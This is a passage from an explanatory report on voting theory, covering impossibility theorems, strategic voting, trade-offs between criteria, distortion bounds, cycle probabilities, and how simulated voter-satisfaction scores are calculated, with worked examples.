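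Jack can get better grades than Jill even when Jill has the better scores, because graders may draw the lines between grades in different places. The philosopher Morreau proved that Arrow's impossibility returns if nothing is known about where each grader draws these lines. Any two sets of grades with the same order could then stand for the same underlying opinions, so grades give no more information than rankings. Under conditions like Arrow's, no rule can then guarantee that its result matches what the graders collectively think.

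This is an extreme case, and it doesn't show that real voters differ so much. Morreau points out that juries and expert panels can train together and compare notes, whereas a country can't train its voters. He also suggests that harsh and generous graders might cancel out in a large electorate, and calls for research on the question. His later paper *Supergrading* presents a way of combining grades that benefits from differing standards, because they help separate items that would otherwise tie.

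Voters' standards may also change with the list of candidates. Suppose five voters score candidates from 0 to 10 and always give their favorite 10 and their least favorite 0. They first choose between A and B, and then a third candidate, C, whom everyone dislikes, enters.

| Voters | A and B only | With C on the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A 10, B 0 | A 10, B 9, C 0 |
| 2 | A 0, B 10 | A 1, B 10, C 0 |
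| Total | A 30, B 20 | A 32, B 47, C 0 |

A wins the first election and B wins the second, though nobody has changed their opinion of A or B. C is therefore a spoiler, even with a total score of zero. Score voting still satisfies the independence condition, which applies only when the scores for A and B stay the same, and here they changed. If points are comparable between voters, the three-candidate ballots are the better guide. They show that the three voters minded B only a little, which the two-candidate ballots did not, so B was the better choice in both elections.

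In this example the median grade would elect A both times, but a losing candidate can change the winner under medians too. Suppose that one of A's three supporters likes C best and gives C 10, A 6 and B 0, while the other four vote as in the right-hand column. A's scores are 10, 10, 6, 1 and 1, with a median of 6. B's are 10, 10, 9, 9 and 0, with a median of 9. C's median is 0, so B wins. Without C, A would beat B by a median of 10 to 0.

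So rated ballots avoid spoilers only if voters hold their standards fixed when the field changes. Balinski and Laraki's Chirac example is a plausible case in which they would, but it doesn't measure whether they do. Balinski and Laraki also tested their method at a Bordeaux wine competition in 2006, where 60 judges graded 1,247 wines on a five-word scale. About 97% of the grades fell in three of the five levels, so the judges were not stretching their grades to fill the scale. But they were experienced tasters and, unlike voters, had no stake in who won.

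### A weaker independence condition

Maskin prefers to keep ranked ballots and weaken the independence condition, so that the group's ordering of two candidates can depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. Under his version, the group must order A and B the same way in two profiles if each voter orders them the same way in both and places the same number of candidates between them in both. Arrow's condition is stricter because it requires the same group ordering even when the number of candidates between A and B changes.

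Maskin gives an example of what the change permits. Of 100 voters, 45 rank A>C>B and 55 rank B>A>C. The Borda count puts A ahead of B by 145 points to 110. If the 45 voters change their ranking to A>B>C, B wins by 155 to 145. Arrow's condition forbids this reversal, but Maskin's allows it because C no longer stands between A and B in those voters' rankings.

Maskin's reason is that the gap between two candidates is probably larger when a third one stands between them. Suppose a voter's utilities for candidates A, B and C are 9, 6 and 1, in some order. If C is in the middle, A and B are 8 apart. Otherwise they are 3 or 5 apart. The inference assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, meaning that before the ballots come in, an outside observer has no reason to expect any candidate's utilities to differ in pattern from another's. Maskin defends this assumption by noting that a society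 chooses its voting rule long before it knows who will run.

But parties choose their candidates after they know the rule. In Maskin's first profile, everybody ranks C directly below A, as voters would rank a near-copy of A from the same party. Without C, B would beat A by 55 to 45. A's party can therefore win under the Borda count by nominating a second, slightly worse candidate. C's place between A and B on the 45 ballots is not evidence of how much those voters dislike B. Dowding's extra alcoholic drinks had the same effect.

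Maskin says that his condition rules out spoilers, which he defines more narrowly than this report does, as candidates who take first-place votes from a similar candidate. In his example, based on the Republican primaries of 2016, 40% of voters rank Trump>Kasich>Rubio, 25% rank Rubio>Kasich>Trump and 35% rank Kasich>Trump>Rubio. Trump wins under plurality. If the 25% ranked Kasich>Trump>Rubio instead, Kasich would win with 60%. No voter ranks Rubio between the other two in either case, so the modified condition requires the same order of Trump and Kasich in both, and plurality fails it. Instant-runoff voting also fails it if the sizes of the 25% and 35% groups are swapped.

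Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition together with several mild ones. The core of his argument uses only the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. If a third of the voters hold each one, A and B must tie. Renaming the candidates gives the same profile, so a rule that put A above B would also have to put B above C and C above A, which is a cycle. A is one place above B in the first and third rankings and two places below B in the second, so under the modified condition the contest between A and B depends only on the share of voters who hold the second ranking. Moving up in voters' rankings must break a tie in a candidate's favor, so A wins if that share is below one third and B wins if it is above. The Borda count gives the same results.

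So one voter who puts B two places above A cancels out two voters who put A one place above B. This compares how strongly different people hold their preferences, which Arrow wanted to avoid, although Maskin does not mention such comparisons in any of his conditions.

Maskin's full theorem also requires that small changes in the electorate not cause sudden jumps in the result, and that when separate groups of voters produce the same strict ranking, the combined electorate elect the same winner. The requirement about combining groups is essential with three candidates. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed other rules that satisfy the modified condition and most of Maskin's other requirements. With more than three candidates and finitely many voters, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that the Borda count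 is the only such rule that also respects unanimous preferences. Maskin's own proof treats the electorate as infinitely divisible. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended it to finite electorates by adding a condition.

### Strategic voting

All these approaches take voters' ballots at face value. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 studied rules that pick one winner from ranked ballots without using chance, and under which at least three candidates can win. They proved that every such rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

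In the 100-voter election, instant-runoff voting elects C, the last choice of A's 40 supporters. If eight of them insincerely rank B first, the first choices are 32 for A, 33 for B and 35 for C, so A drops out and B beats C by 65 to 35. If only seven do, B still drops out first and C wins. The eighth voter's insincere ballot therefore changes the winner from that voter's last choice to their second choice.

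Single-peaked preferences also offer a way around this theorem. Suppose each voter names a favorite point on a line and the median point wins. A voter whose favorite lies to the right of the median can change the result only by naming a point to the left of the median, which moves the result further from that favorite. Moulin used his phantom voters to describe a family of rules under which no voter gains by misreporting a favorite. The rules lose this protection when preferences no longer fit on a single line.

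The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only rankings, so it doesn't apply to rated ballots, but Gibbard proved a wider result in the same 1973 paper. It covers any voting method that doesn't use chance, whether voters rank, score or approve candidates. If at least three candidates can win and there is no dictator, then at least one voter can have preferences for which no single ballot is best regardless of how the others vote.

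For example, suppose a voter in an approval election ranks A>B>C. If the other voters give A and B 10 approvals each and C 3, this voter should approve only A, who then wins. If they give A 3 approvals and B and C 10 each, the voter should also approve B, who then beats C. Both ballots are sincere in the sense used earlier, but the voter has to guess how others will vote to choose well between them.

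Maskin notes that voters have a reason to exaggerate their scores even when there are only two candidates, while majority rule gives them no reason to misstate a preference in that case. In the five-voter example with C on the ballot, the three voters who scored A 10 and B 9 could have given B 0, and A would then have won by 32 to 20. No one can tell from the ballots whether voters stretched their scores on purpose or out of habit.

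Medians limit this kind of exaggeration but don't prevent it. Suppose B has a higher median than A, but one voter grades A above B. That voter can raise A's median only if their grade for A is at or below it, and can lower B's median only if their grade for B is at or above it. The voter can't do both, because their grade for B would then be higher than their grade for A. But changing one median may be enough to change the winner, and Balinski and Laraki proved that no grading method removes this opportunity altogether.

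Voters need information to use these opportunities. A's supporters in the instant-runoff example need to know that A would lose the final to C and that eight votes are enough to keep B from being eliminated. If the polls are wrong and A could have won, they give up their chance of winning. The theorems don't show how often voters have such opportunities or act on them, so researchers have measured this with surveys and experiments.

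## Why theorems do not pick a best voting method

Arrow and Gibbard showed what no voting method can do. Other theorists can often prove that one method is the best once they fix a goal and make some assumptions about voters. But the best method depends on the goal and assumptions, and mathematics can't show which goals and assumptions fit a real electorate.

### Safe favorites and safe second choices

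Wolk and colleagues discuss two conflicting criteria, which are versions of the favorite betrayal criterion and later-no-harm. Small studies the favorite betrayal criterion, under which voters never need to list another candidate ahead of their favorite, in *Geometric construction of voting methods that protect voters' first choices* (2010). Douglas Woodall discusses later-no-harm, under which adding a lower choice never harms a candidate already listed, in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (1994).

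Instant-runoff voting meets later-no-harm because it ignores a voter's second choice until the first has been eliminated, but it fails the favorite betrayal criterion. In the 100-voter election, A's supporters could get B instead of C only if at least eight of them ranked B ahead of A. Approval voting meets the favorite betrayal criterion because approving a favorite can never hurt, but it fails later-no-harm because also approving a second candidate can make that candidate beat the favorite. The table follows Electowiki's *Table of voting method criteria*, except that Electowiki counts approval voting as technically passing later-no-harm because an approval ballot has no lower choices.

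| Method | Is it always safe to put a favorite on top? | Is it always safe to add a lower choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes, because the ballot has no lower choices |
| Instant-runoff voting | No | Yes |
| Borda count | No | No |
| Condorcet methods | No | No |
| Approval, score voting, majority judgment | Yes | No |

Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice meets both criteria, but few people would want to choose a mayor that way.

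Woodall (1996), in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules*, proved that no Condorcet method can satisfy later-no-harm. Suppose there are 15 voters. Three list only A, three only B and three only C, while two rank A>C>B, two rank B>A>C and two rank C>B>A. The candidates are in identical positions, so a fair method must declare a tie. In a large electorate with these proportions, changing a few ballots would break the tie. Suppose that A then wins. If the voters who listed only A add B as their second choice, B beats A by about 7 to 5 and C by about 8 to 7. B is now the Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet method must elect B. A loses because A's own supporters added a second choice, which violates later-no-harm. The same argument works if B or C wins the broken tie.

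Later-no-harm therefore comes at a price. In the 100-voter election, instant-runoff voting protects the first choice of A's supporters but misses the Condorcet winner.

Campaigners disagree about whether satisfying later-no-harm is worth the trade-off. FairVote, which promotes instant-runoff voting, argues that only methods satisfying it deserve serious consideration for government elections. The Center for Election Science replies that voters can still hurt themselves by ranking more candidates, even if they can't hurt the candidates they have already ranked. Woodall reports that the philosopher Michael Dummett called the property "quite unreasonable". The choice depends partly on how voters behave. Later-no-harm matters a lot if voters under approval voting often refuse to approve anyone but their favorite, while the favorite betrayal criterion matters more if voters under instant-runoff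 voting often abandon their favorites. A single voter almost never changes a result, but Small points out that campaigners can advise whole groups of voters.

Adding more criteria doesn't settle which method is best. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, cites a comparison by the political scientist Dan Felsenthal of 18 methods on 16 criteria. Every method failed at least six, so choosing one means deciding which failures to accept. Darlington favors a version of Smith/minimax and argues for dismissing all eight criteria that he lists minimax as failing. Woodall gave up later-no-harm and the Condorcet criterion in his own method to gain five monotonicity properties that instant-runoff voting lacks. Both give reasons, but a reader who weighs the criteria differently could accept every proof and still choose another method.

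### Voting as a search for the right answer

Condorcet suggested that there may be a correct ranking of the candidates, which voters try to identify but sometimes get wrong, as jurors do with a verdict. If so, the best method is the one most likely to recover that ranking from the ballots. The economist Peyton Young revived this idea in the late twentieth century.

Suppose that each voter orders any pair of candidates correctly with probability p > ½, and that voters err independently. If the true ranking agrees with the ballots on k of N pairwise judgments, the probability of getting those ballots is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. The ranking that agrees with the most judgments is therefore the most likely to be the true one. Kemeny's rule, a Condorcet method, picks that ranking.

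Condorcet's example of 81 voters, in which A is the Condorcet winner and B the Borda winner, contains 243 pairwise judgments. The ranking A>B>C agrees with 170 of them and B>A>C with 169, so A>B>C is more likely to be the true ranking. Finding only the best candidate requires adding up the probabilities of all the rankings that put the same candidate first. A is still more likely to be the best unless p, the probability that a voter judges a pair correctly, is below about 51.5%, in which case B is.

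In 2005 the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that every voting rule that awards points by position is the best estimator for some pattern of voter errors. The Borda count with three candidates is the best estimator if each voter puts the truly best candidate first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7, and orders the other two at random. Each extra Borda point then doubles the likelihood that a candidate is the best. In the 81-voter example, B has 109 points and A has 101, so B is 2⁸ = 256 times as likely as A to be the best candidate. Conitzer and Sandholm also found that some common rules are not the best estimator for any pattern in which voters err independently.

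So A and B can each be the best estimate from the same 81 ballots, depending on how voters make mistakes. The approach also assumes that there is a right answer. This assumption is reasonable when a jury decides whether a defendant committed a crime, but much less so when voters disagree because a tax would help some of them and hurt others.

### The greatest total benefit

Another goal is to elect the candidate with the highest total utility, even though the ballots show only rankings. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, assume that each voter's utilities come independently from the same known distribution, which treats all the candidates alike. The best estimate of a voter's utility for their second choice is then the average utility of a second choice, and likewise for every other place. Adding these averages across the ballots gives the best estimate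 of each candidate's total. The best method for this goal is therefore a positional rule, which awards a fixed number of points for each place.

The distribution of voters' utilities determines how many points each rank should get. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a voter's first, second and third choices among three candidates have average utilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. These are evenly spaced, so the Borda count is the best method. Now assume instead that each voter has only a 10% chance of liking any given candidate, with a utility of 1 for candidates they like and 0 for the rest. Voters rank equally good candidates at random. Under this assumption, a different candidate wins the 100-voter election.

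| Distribution of utilities | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 45.0 | 56.3 | 48.8 |
| 1 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 0.271 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 10.2 |

The best choice is B under the first distribution and A, the plurality winner, under the second, even though 60 voters rank A last. In the second case, most voters like no candidate except perhaps their first choice, so electing their second choice would benefit them very little.

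José Apesteguia, Miguel Ballester and Rosa Ferrer studied similar questions in 2011. Their proofs mainly concern two voters and three candidates, with utilities drawn independently from one of a family of distributions that includes the uniform distribution. Their simulations with more voters led them to conjecture that the Borda count is the best positional rule for total utility in very large electorates. Pivato (2013) proved the conjecture in *Statistical utilitarianism*.

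Pivato also showed that the choice of method can matter less in large electorates. He first considers a planner who sees every voter's utilities with random errors and doesn't know how strongly one voter's feelings compare with another's. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, they tend to cancel. In his example, with 600,000 voters and utilities between −9 and 9, there is a 99% chance that the average utility of the planner's choice is within 0.2 of the best possible. He proved similar results for the Borda count, approval voting and every Condorcet method, each under its own conditions. Where all those conditions hold, these methods would nearly always elect the best candidate or one close to it.

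However, the conditions are hard to meet. A larger electorate doesn't help if the same misleading news story pushes everyone's judgment in the same direction, or if one side cares much more than the other. If 51% of voters slightly prefer B and 49% strongly prefer A, majority rule elects B however many people vote, although A has the higher total utility. Pivato also largely sets strategic voting aside.

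### Guarding against the worst case

Results about averages depend on a distribution that nobody knows. Computer scientists have tried to avoid this problem by asking how bad a method's choice could be, given the ballots. They call this the method's distortion. In the most studied version, voters and candidates are points in an unknown space, and voters rank the candidates from nearest to farthest. The distortion is the largest possible ratio of the winner's average distance from the voters to the best candidate's. A method with a distortion of 1 would always elect a best candidate.

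An election with two voters is enough to show that some loss is unavoidable. Voter 1 prefers A and voter 2 prefers B. Suppose the method elects A. Voter 1 might be halfway between the candidates, one unit from each, while voter 2 might be at the same point as B, two units from A. A's average distance from the voters is then 1.5 and B's is 0.5, a ratio of 3. If the method elects B, the mirror-image arrangement gives the same ratio. Therefore, no method that avoids chance can guarantee a distortion below 3. In either arrangement, tossing a coin gives an expected average distance of 1, which is twice that of the better candidate.

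Two methods achieve a distortion of exactly 3. In the simpler one, Plurality Veto, candidates start with one point for each voter who ranks them first. The voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those who still have points, and the last candidate with a point wins. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) note in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that electing a Condorcet winner, when there is one, also guarantees at most 3. Copeland's method, which elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head contests, guarantees at most 5.

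Familiar methods have higher distortion. *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* includes a 2019 table of known results, which gives both plurality and the Borda count a distortion of 2m − 1 with m candidates, or 9 with five. *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (2021) proves that the distortion of instant-runoff voting grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of candidates, and never exceeds 15 when all voters and candidates are on one line.

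Methods that use chance can achieve a distortion below 3. Cai and colleagues found one with a distortion of at most 2.1248, and other researchers had already shown that no method can get below 2.1126. But these lotteries may elect a candidate whom most voters find unacceptable. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) proved in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that a lottery between two well-chosen candidates can also beat 3, although the guaranteed improvement is extremely small.

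These guarantees assume that preferences behave like distances, though they assume nothing about how common any arrangement of voters is. Replacing the distance assumption can reverse the ranking of methods. In another model, each voter has utilities that add up to 1 and can be divided among the candidates in any way, and distortion is the best candidate's total utility divided by the winner's. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports that plurality is then within a constant factor of the best possible distortion for a method that does not use chance. Plurality's distortion grows with the square of the number of candidates, while the Borda count's has no limit.

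Suppose 60 voters rank A>B>C>D and 40 rank D>B>C>A. The Borda count elects B with 200 points, against 180 for A, 120 for D and 100 for C. If voters care almost only about their first choice, B is worth almost nothing to anyone, and the ratio of A's total value to B's has no upper bound. But if voters value their second choice 80% as much as their first and their last choice not at all, B's total value is 80 to A's 60, and B is the better choice. In a worst-case analysis, only the first case counts, however unlikely it is.

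Allowing voters to make mistakes reverses the ranking again. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that voters perceive them with random error, with a number β measuring how accurately they rank. When β is 5, a voter puts the better of two candidates first 62% of the time if their utilities differ by 0.1, and 99% of the time if they differ by 1. The Borda count and Copeland's method then have a distortion of at most 5.1 in very large electorates, however many candidates run. Plurality's distortion is at least about 9 with 20 candidates and grows as more enter. The guarantee for the Borda count weakens as β rises and disappears when voters make no mistakes. Random errors help because voters who see little difference between two candidates split almost evenly between them, so the sizes of the majorities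 carry information about how strongly people feel.

A method with a poor worst case can still do well in typical cases. *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (2023) tested methods on real data, including people's ratings of jokes, and the Borda count generally did best of the ranked methods. Methods that used chance often did worse than simple methods that didn't, because the raters largely agreed.

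But averaging still requires assumptions. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, drew every voter's utility for every candidate independently from the same distribution. They found a distribution for which no ranked method does much better than picking a winner at random. Nearly all its utilities are 0, and on average only one voter in the whole electorate likes one candidate, so the rankings are almost entirely noise. But when utilities are spread evenly between two positive numbers, even a random winner has an average distortion of at most 2.

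### How often cycles must occur

Theorists can also calculate how often Arrow's conditions conflict if they make an assumption about how voters rank the candidates. The usual assumption, called impartial culture, is that each voter is equally likely to choose any ranking, independently of the other voters. Under this assumption, three voters ranking three candidates produce a majority cycle 5.6% of the time.

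The calculation for a large electorate is also short. Score each voter +1 for preferring A to B and −1 for the reverse, and do the same for B against C and for C against A. A cycle occurs when all three totals have the same sign. Any two of a voter's scores have a correlation of −1/3, because someone who prefers A to B is less likely than not to prefer B to C. With many voters, the totals follow a normal distribution, and the probability of a cycle approaches

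1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud published this figure in 1952. The chance of no Condorcet winner rises to about 18% with four candidates and 25% with five.

Other ways of comparing candidates in pairs might produce fewer cycles than majority rule, but Gil Kalai proved in 2002 that cycles can become very rare only if the rule is almost a dictatorship. His theorem covers three candidates and rules that satisfy independence and treat the candidates alike. Under impartial culture, if such a rule produces a cycle with probability ε, it differs from some dictatorship in at most a fraction Kε of cases, where K is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of voters. Elchanan Mossel extended the result to any number of candidates in 2012. Work by Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz implies that if no single voter has much influence,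 the lowest possible rate of cycles with three candidates is about 8.8%.

Kalai's and Mossel's theorems address how often the failures in Arrow's theorem occur, but only for an electorate in which every pair of candidates is expected to tie. Real electorates usually lean one way. If each of 100,000 independent voters has a 51% chance of preferring A to B, A's expected lead is 2,000 votes, more than six times the typical random variation of 316. Leans this small decide nearly every pairwise contest in a large electorate, and the results usually form a consistent ranking. The American elections in *BallotRank* lacked a Condorcet winner far less often than impartial culture predicts. The theorems also do not help to choose between plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Borda count, because all three violate independence and never produce cycles.

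### A vote among voting theorists

Theorems don't establish a best voting method, but experts might still agree on one. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) describes a workshop in Normandy in the summer of 2010, where specialists in voting procedures voted on the best rule for electing the mayor of their town. They nominated 18 rules, and 22 participants voted, using approval voting.

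| Rule | Approvals out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Approval voting | 15 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 10 |
| Copeland's method | 9 |
| Kemeny's rule | 8 |
| Two-round runoff | 6 |
| Majority judgment | 5 |
| Borda count | 4 |
| Score voting | 2 |
| Plurality | 0 |

The table leaves out nine less familiar rules, none of which got more than six approvals. Two of them, like plurality, got none.

Laslier acknowledges that the vote was improvised. Some participants imagined a large electorate choosing the mayor, and others imagined a small city council doing so. Two were campaigners for instant-runoff voting. The method of voting may also have affected the result. William Gehrlein remarked that approval voting was the clear winner "when voting is done by Approval Voting". William Zwicker, who had suggested the vote, approved many rules partly to make plurality look bad.

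The participants' explanations are more informative than the totals. Felsenthal approved only Kemeny's rule and Copeland's method. He ranked approval voting 16th of the 18 rules, two places below plurality, because he believes that a Condorcet winner should always win and that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. Laslier gave approval voting 99 points out of 100 and plurality none. He thinks a candidate whom 49% strongly prefer should beat one whom 51% slightly prefer. Both men know the theorems, and they disagree about whether strength of preference should count.

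The vote is decent evidence that specialists dislike plurality, since people with such different values all declined to approve it. Nicholas Miller noted, though, that plurality works perfectly well in most American general elections, because they usually have only two serious candidates. The vote is much weaker evidence for approval voting, because seven of the 22 didn't approve it, and Vincent Merlin, who did, wanted more experience of it in real political elections.

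Several participants thought the missing evidence was about how often rules perform well or badly. Gehrlein argued that anyone can invent an example in which a given rule performs badly, so the practical question is how likely such examples are. Nicolaus Tideman wanted to know whether voters would trust a rule, how often it would find the candidate with the greatest total utility, and how well it would resist strategic voting. He guessed that minimax would do best, but added that "the empirical work that would justify this guess remains to be done".

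## How simulated voter satisfaction is calculated

Computer simulations can estimate two of the things that Tideman wanted to know about a voting method: how close it comes to electing the candidate with the greatest total utility, and how well it resists strategic voting. They can't show whether voters would trust it. Shentrup explains in *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index* that utilities can't be worked out from votes, so researchers start with the utilities and work out the votes, using assumptions about how honest and well informed the voters are.

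### One simulated election

Wolk and colleagues divide a simulated election into six steps.

1. Create the voters and candidates. The preference model is the rule for doing this. A spatial model, for example, places everyone at a point in a space of issues.
2. Give each voter a utility for every candidate. In a spatial model, utility falls as the distance between voter and candidate grows.
3. Poll the voters, with some error.
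4. Fill in an honest ballot for each voter and find the winner under each method.
5. Fill in new ballots for voters who also consider the poll, and find the winners again.
6. Let one group of voters try a particular trick, such as ranking a stronger candidate above their favorite, and see whether the winner changes.

The program then starts again with new voters and candidates, thousands of times over. Suppose that the first two steps have produced the 100-voter election from the first section, with these utilities:

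| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 35 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Total utility | 400 | 700 | 450 |

In Wolk and colleagues' poll, voters approve only candidates who are at least 70% of the way up their own scale. No voter's second choice reaches that threshold in this example, so the poll shows A at 40%, C at 35% and B at 25%. The program then adds a random error to each figure, typically about five percentage points. If everyone votes honestly, A wins under plurality, C wins under instant-runoff voting, and B wins under the Borda count and every Condorcet method.

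The fifth step requires a rule for using the poll. Under plurality, the voter multiplies each candidate's estimated chance of winning by how much better that candidate is than the result the voter expects, then votes for the candidate with the highest product. Suppose the poll implies that A has a 65% chance, C 30% and B 5%. B's supporters expect a utility of 0.65 × 0 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.7. The product is 0.05 × (10 − 1.7) ≈ 0.42 for B and 0.30 × (4 − 1.7) = 0.69 for C, so they switch to C. The other voters don't change their votes, and C beats A by 60 votes to 40.

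### From the winner to a score

The formula for a method's score is

voter satisfaction efficiency = (W − R) / (O − R)

W is the average total utility of the winners that the method elects, R is the average for a candidate drawn at random, and O is the average for the best candidate in each election. In the example, R is (400 + 700 + 450) / 3 ≈ 516.7. B is the best candidate and scores 100%. C scores (450 − 516.7) / (700 − 516.7) ≈ −36%, and A scores about −64%. A negative score means that choosing a candidate at random would do better on average. Strategic voting under plurality raises the score here because it replaces A with C.

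Now suppose that the voters who gave B a 6 like B less and give B a 1. Everyone's ranking stays the same, but the totals become 400 for A, 325 for B and 450 for C. C is now the best candidate, A scores about 14%, and B scores about −114%. The next table is based on honest voters, who approve every candidate they like better than average under approval voting and report their exact utilities under score voting.

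| Method | Winner if B is a good second choice (6) | Score | Winner if B is a poor second choice (1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | −64% | A | 14% |
| Instant-runoff voting | C | −36% | C | 100% |
| Borda count, Condorcet methods | B | 100% | B | −114% |
| Approval voting | B | 100% | A | 14% |
| Score voting | B | 100% | C | 100% |

The ranked ballots are identical in the two cases, so no method of counting them could elect the best candidate in both. Score voting does, but only because voters in the example give scores that reflect how much they care. In simulations, honest voters usually stretch their scores so that their favorite gets the maximum and their least favorite gets the minimum. Someone who barely cares can then cast the same ballot as someone who cares a great deal, so score voting falls short of 100%.

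Approval voting's score depends heavily on the threshold the program assumes honest voters use to approve candidates. Wolk and colleagues assume that honest voters approve only candidates whose utility is at least 40% of the way from the average candidate's to the favorite's. For A's supporters in the first case, the average is 5.3, so the threshold is 7.2 and they no longer approve B. C's supporters don't approve B either. A then wins with 40 approvals, and approval voting's score drops from 100% to −64%, even though the utilities are the same.

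The formula averages the utilities before dividing, and this order can change which method scores higher. If a simulation consisted of just these two elections, Condorcet methods would score 48% and instant-runoff voting −3%. Scoring each election separately and averaging the scores would give Condorcet methods −7% and instant-runoff voting 32%. That approach gives both elections equal weight, although voters have much more at stake in the first election, where the best candidate beats a random one by 183 points, compared with 58 in the second.

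The score is also easy to mistake for a success rate. A method that always elected a candidate almost as good as the best one would score close to 100% without ever electing the best. The Equal Vote Coalition, which Wolk runs, treats the score as a success rate in *Election Accuracy*, which reports that instant-runoff voting elects the correct winner 80–91% of the time.

### Effectiveness and regret

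The economist Robert Weber introduced the formula in the late 1970s as a measure of "effectiveness", before it had its current name. His *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* uses it to compare families of voting methods. He assumed that every voter's utility for every candidate is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and he let the number of voters grow without limit, so he could solve the problem with algebra instead of a computer. The GitHub user endolith has transcribed his results in *Some quotes from Weber (1978)*, and some of them appear here.

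| Candidates | Plurality | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.65% | 81.65% |
| 3 | 75.00% | 86.60% |
| 5 | 64.55% | 91.29% |
| 10 | 49.79% | 95.35% |

With m candidates, plurality's score is √(3m)/(m + 1) and the Borda count's is √(m/(m + 1)). As m grows, plurality's score falls because its ballot still records only one name, while the Borda count's rises because a candidate's place in a longer ranking is a better guide to the voter's utility for that candidate.

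With two candidates, all the usual methods reduce to majority voting, which scores less than 100% because a majority can prefer the worse candidate. A vote records only which candidate the voter prefers, not by how much. In a very large electorate of this kind, a method's score equals the correlation between each voter's vote, counted as +1 or −1, and the difference in utility the voter gets from the two candidates. That difference has an average size of 1/3 and a standard deviation of √(1/6), so the score is (1/3)/√(1/6) = √(2/3) ≈ 81.65%.

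Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for score voting, which he calls range voting, uses a related measure called Bayesian regret. Smith (2000), *Range voting*, defines a method's Bayesian regret as the average amount by which the winner's total utility falls short of the best candidate's. In the notation above, regret is O − W, and a random winner's regret is O − R. Since (W − R)/(O − R) = 1 − (O − W)/(O − R), voter satisfaction efficiency is 1 minus the method's regret divided by a random winner's regret. When instant-runoff voting elects C in the first worked case, its regret is 700 − 450 = 250 and a random winner's is 183.3, so the score is 1 − 250/183.3 ≈ −36%, as before.

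Regret on its own is hard to compare between simulations because it depends on the units and the size of the electorate. In Smith's simulations with four candidates and random utilities, plurality with honest voters had a regret of 0.38 for 20 voters and 1.26 for 200. But a random winner's regret grew at nearly the same rate, so plurality's satisfaction score fell only from about 72% to about 70%.

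Smith compared 31 methods, or more exactly 31 combinations of a method with a way of voting, across 144 settings. He varied the number of voters from 5 to 200, the number of candidates from two to five, and the way the program generated utilities. Each setting had at least 666,666 simulated elections, so chance contributes almost nothing to the differences he found. Score voting had the lowest regret in every setting, with honest voters and with strategic ones. Shentrup converted some of the results into percentages. These are for five candidates and 20 voters with random utilities:

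| Method | Honest voters | Strategic voters |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting | 96.7% | 79.0% |
| Borda count | 91.3% | 53.3% |
| Approval voting | 86.3% | 79.0% |
| A Condorcet method | 85.2% | 42.6% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 78.5% | 39.1% |
| Plurality | 67.6% | 39.1% |

Shentrup says that adopting score voting "effectively doubles the benefit brought about by the invention of democracy", since plurality's 39% becomes 79%. This comparison uses the strategic column, which depends on an odd assumption about polls. Smith's voters always believe that candidates 1 and 2 are the frontrunners, whatever the simulated electorate thinks of them. Under plurality and instant-runoff voting, strategic voters put one of these two first, so the one the majority prefers wins. This is about as good as a majority vote between two candidates drawn at random, which gave a regret of 0.91523 in Smith's figures,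 compared with 0.91522 for both strategic plurality and strategic instant-runoff voting. Real polls usually identify candidates with considerable support, so these figures exaggerate the damage that strategic voting does.

Smith also simulated voters who misjudge their own utilities. With random errors about as large as the whole range of utilities, 200 honest voters and five candidates, the regrets correspond to scores of about 26% for score voting, 22% for instant-runoff voting and 19% for plurality. Score voting still came first, but its lead over plurality shrank from about 29 points in the table to 8. The choice of method matters much less if voters know very little about the candidates.

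One disagreement between simulations came from a value judgment about whether strong preferences should count more than weak ones. In the 1980s, the mathematician Samuel Merrill ran simulations that gave every two-candidate election a score of 100%, because he first rescaled each voter's utilities to the same range. With two candidates, this makes every voter's preference equally strong, so the majority's choice always has the highest total utility. Smith, who had suspected bugs in Merrill's program, didn't rescale utilities, and neither did Weber. In their simulations, a few voters with strong preferences can outweigh many with weak ones.

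### Where the voters come from

Independent random utilities are simple, but they make every ranking equally likely, as impartial culture does. Jameson Quinn, the statistician who named voter satisfaction efficiency, notes that elections in this model are unnaturally close to ties. These elections therefore rarely test whether a method elects a clearly superior candidate.

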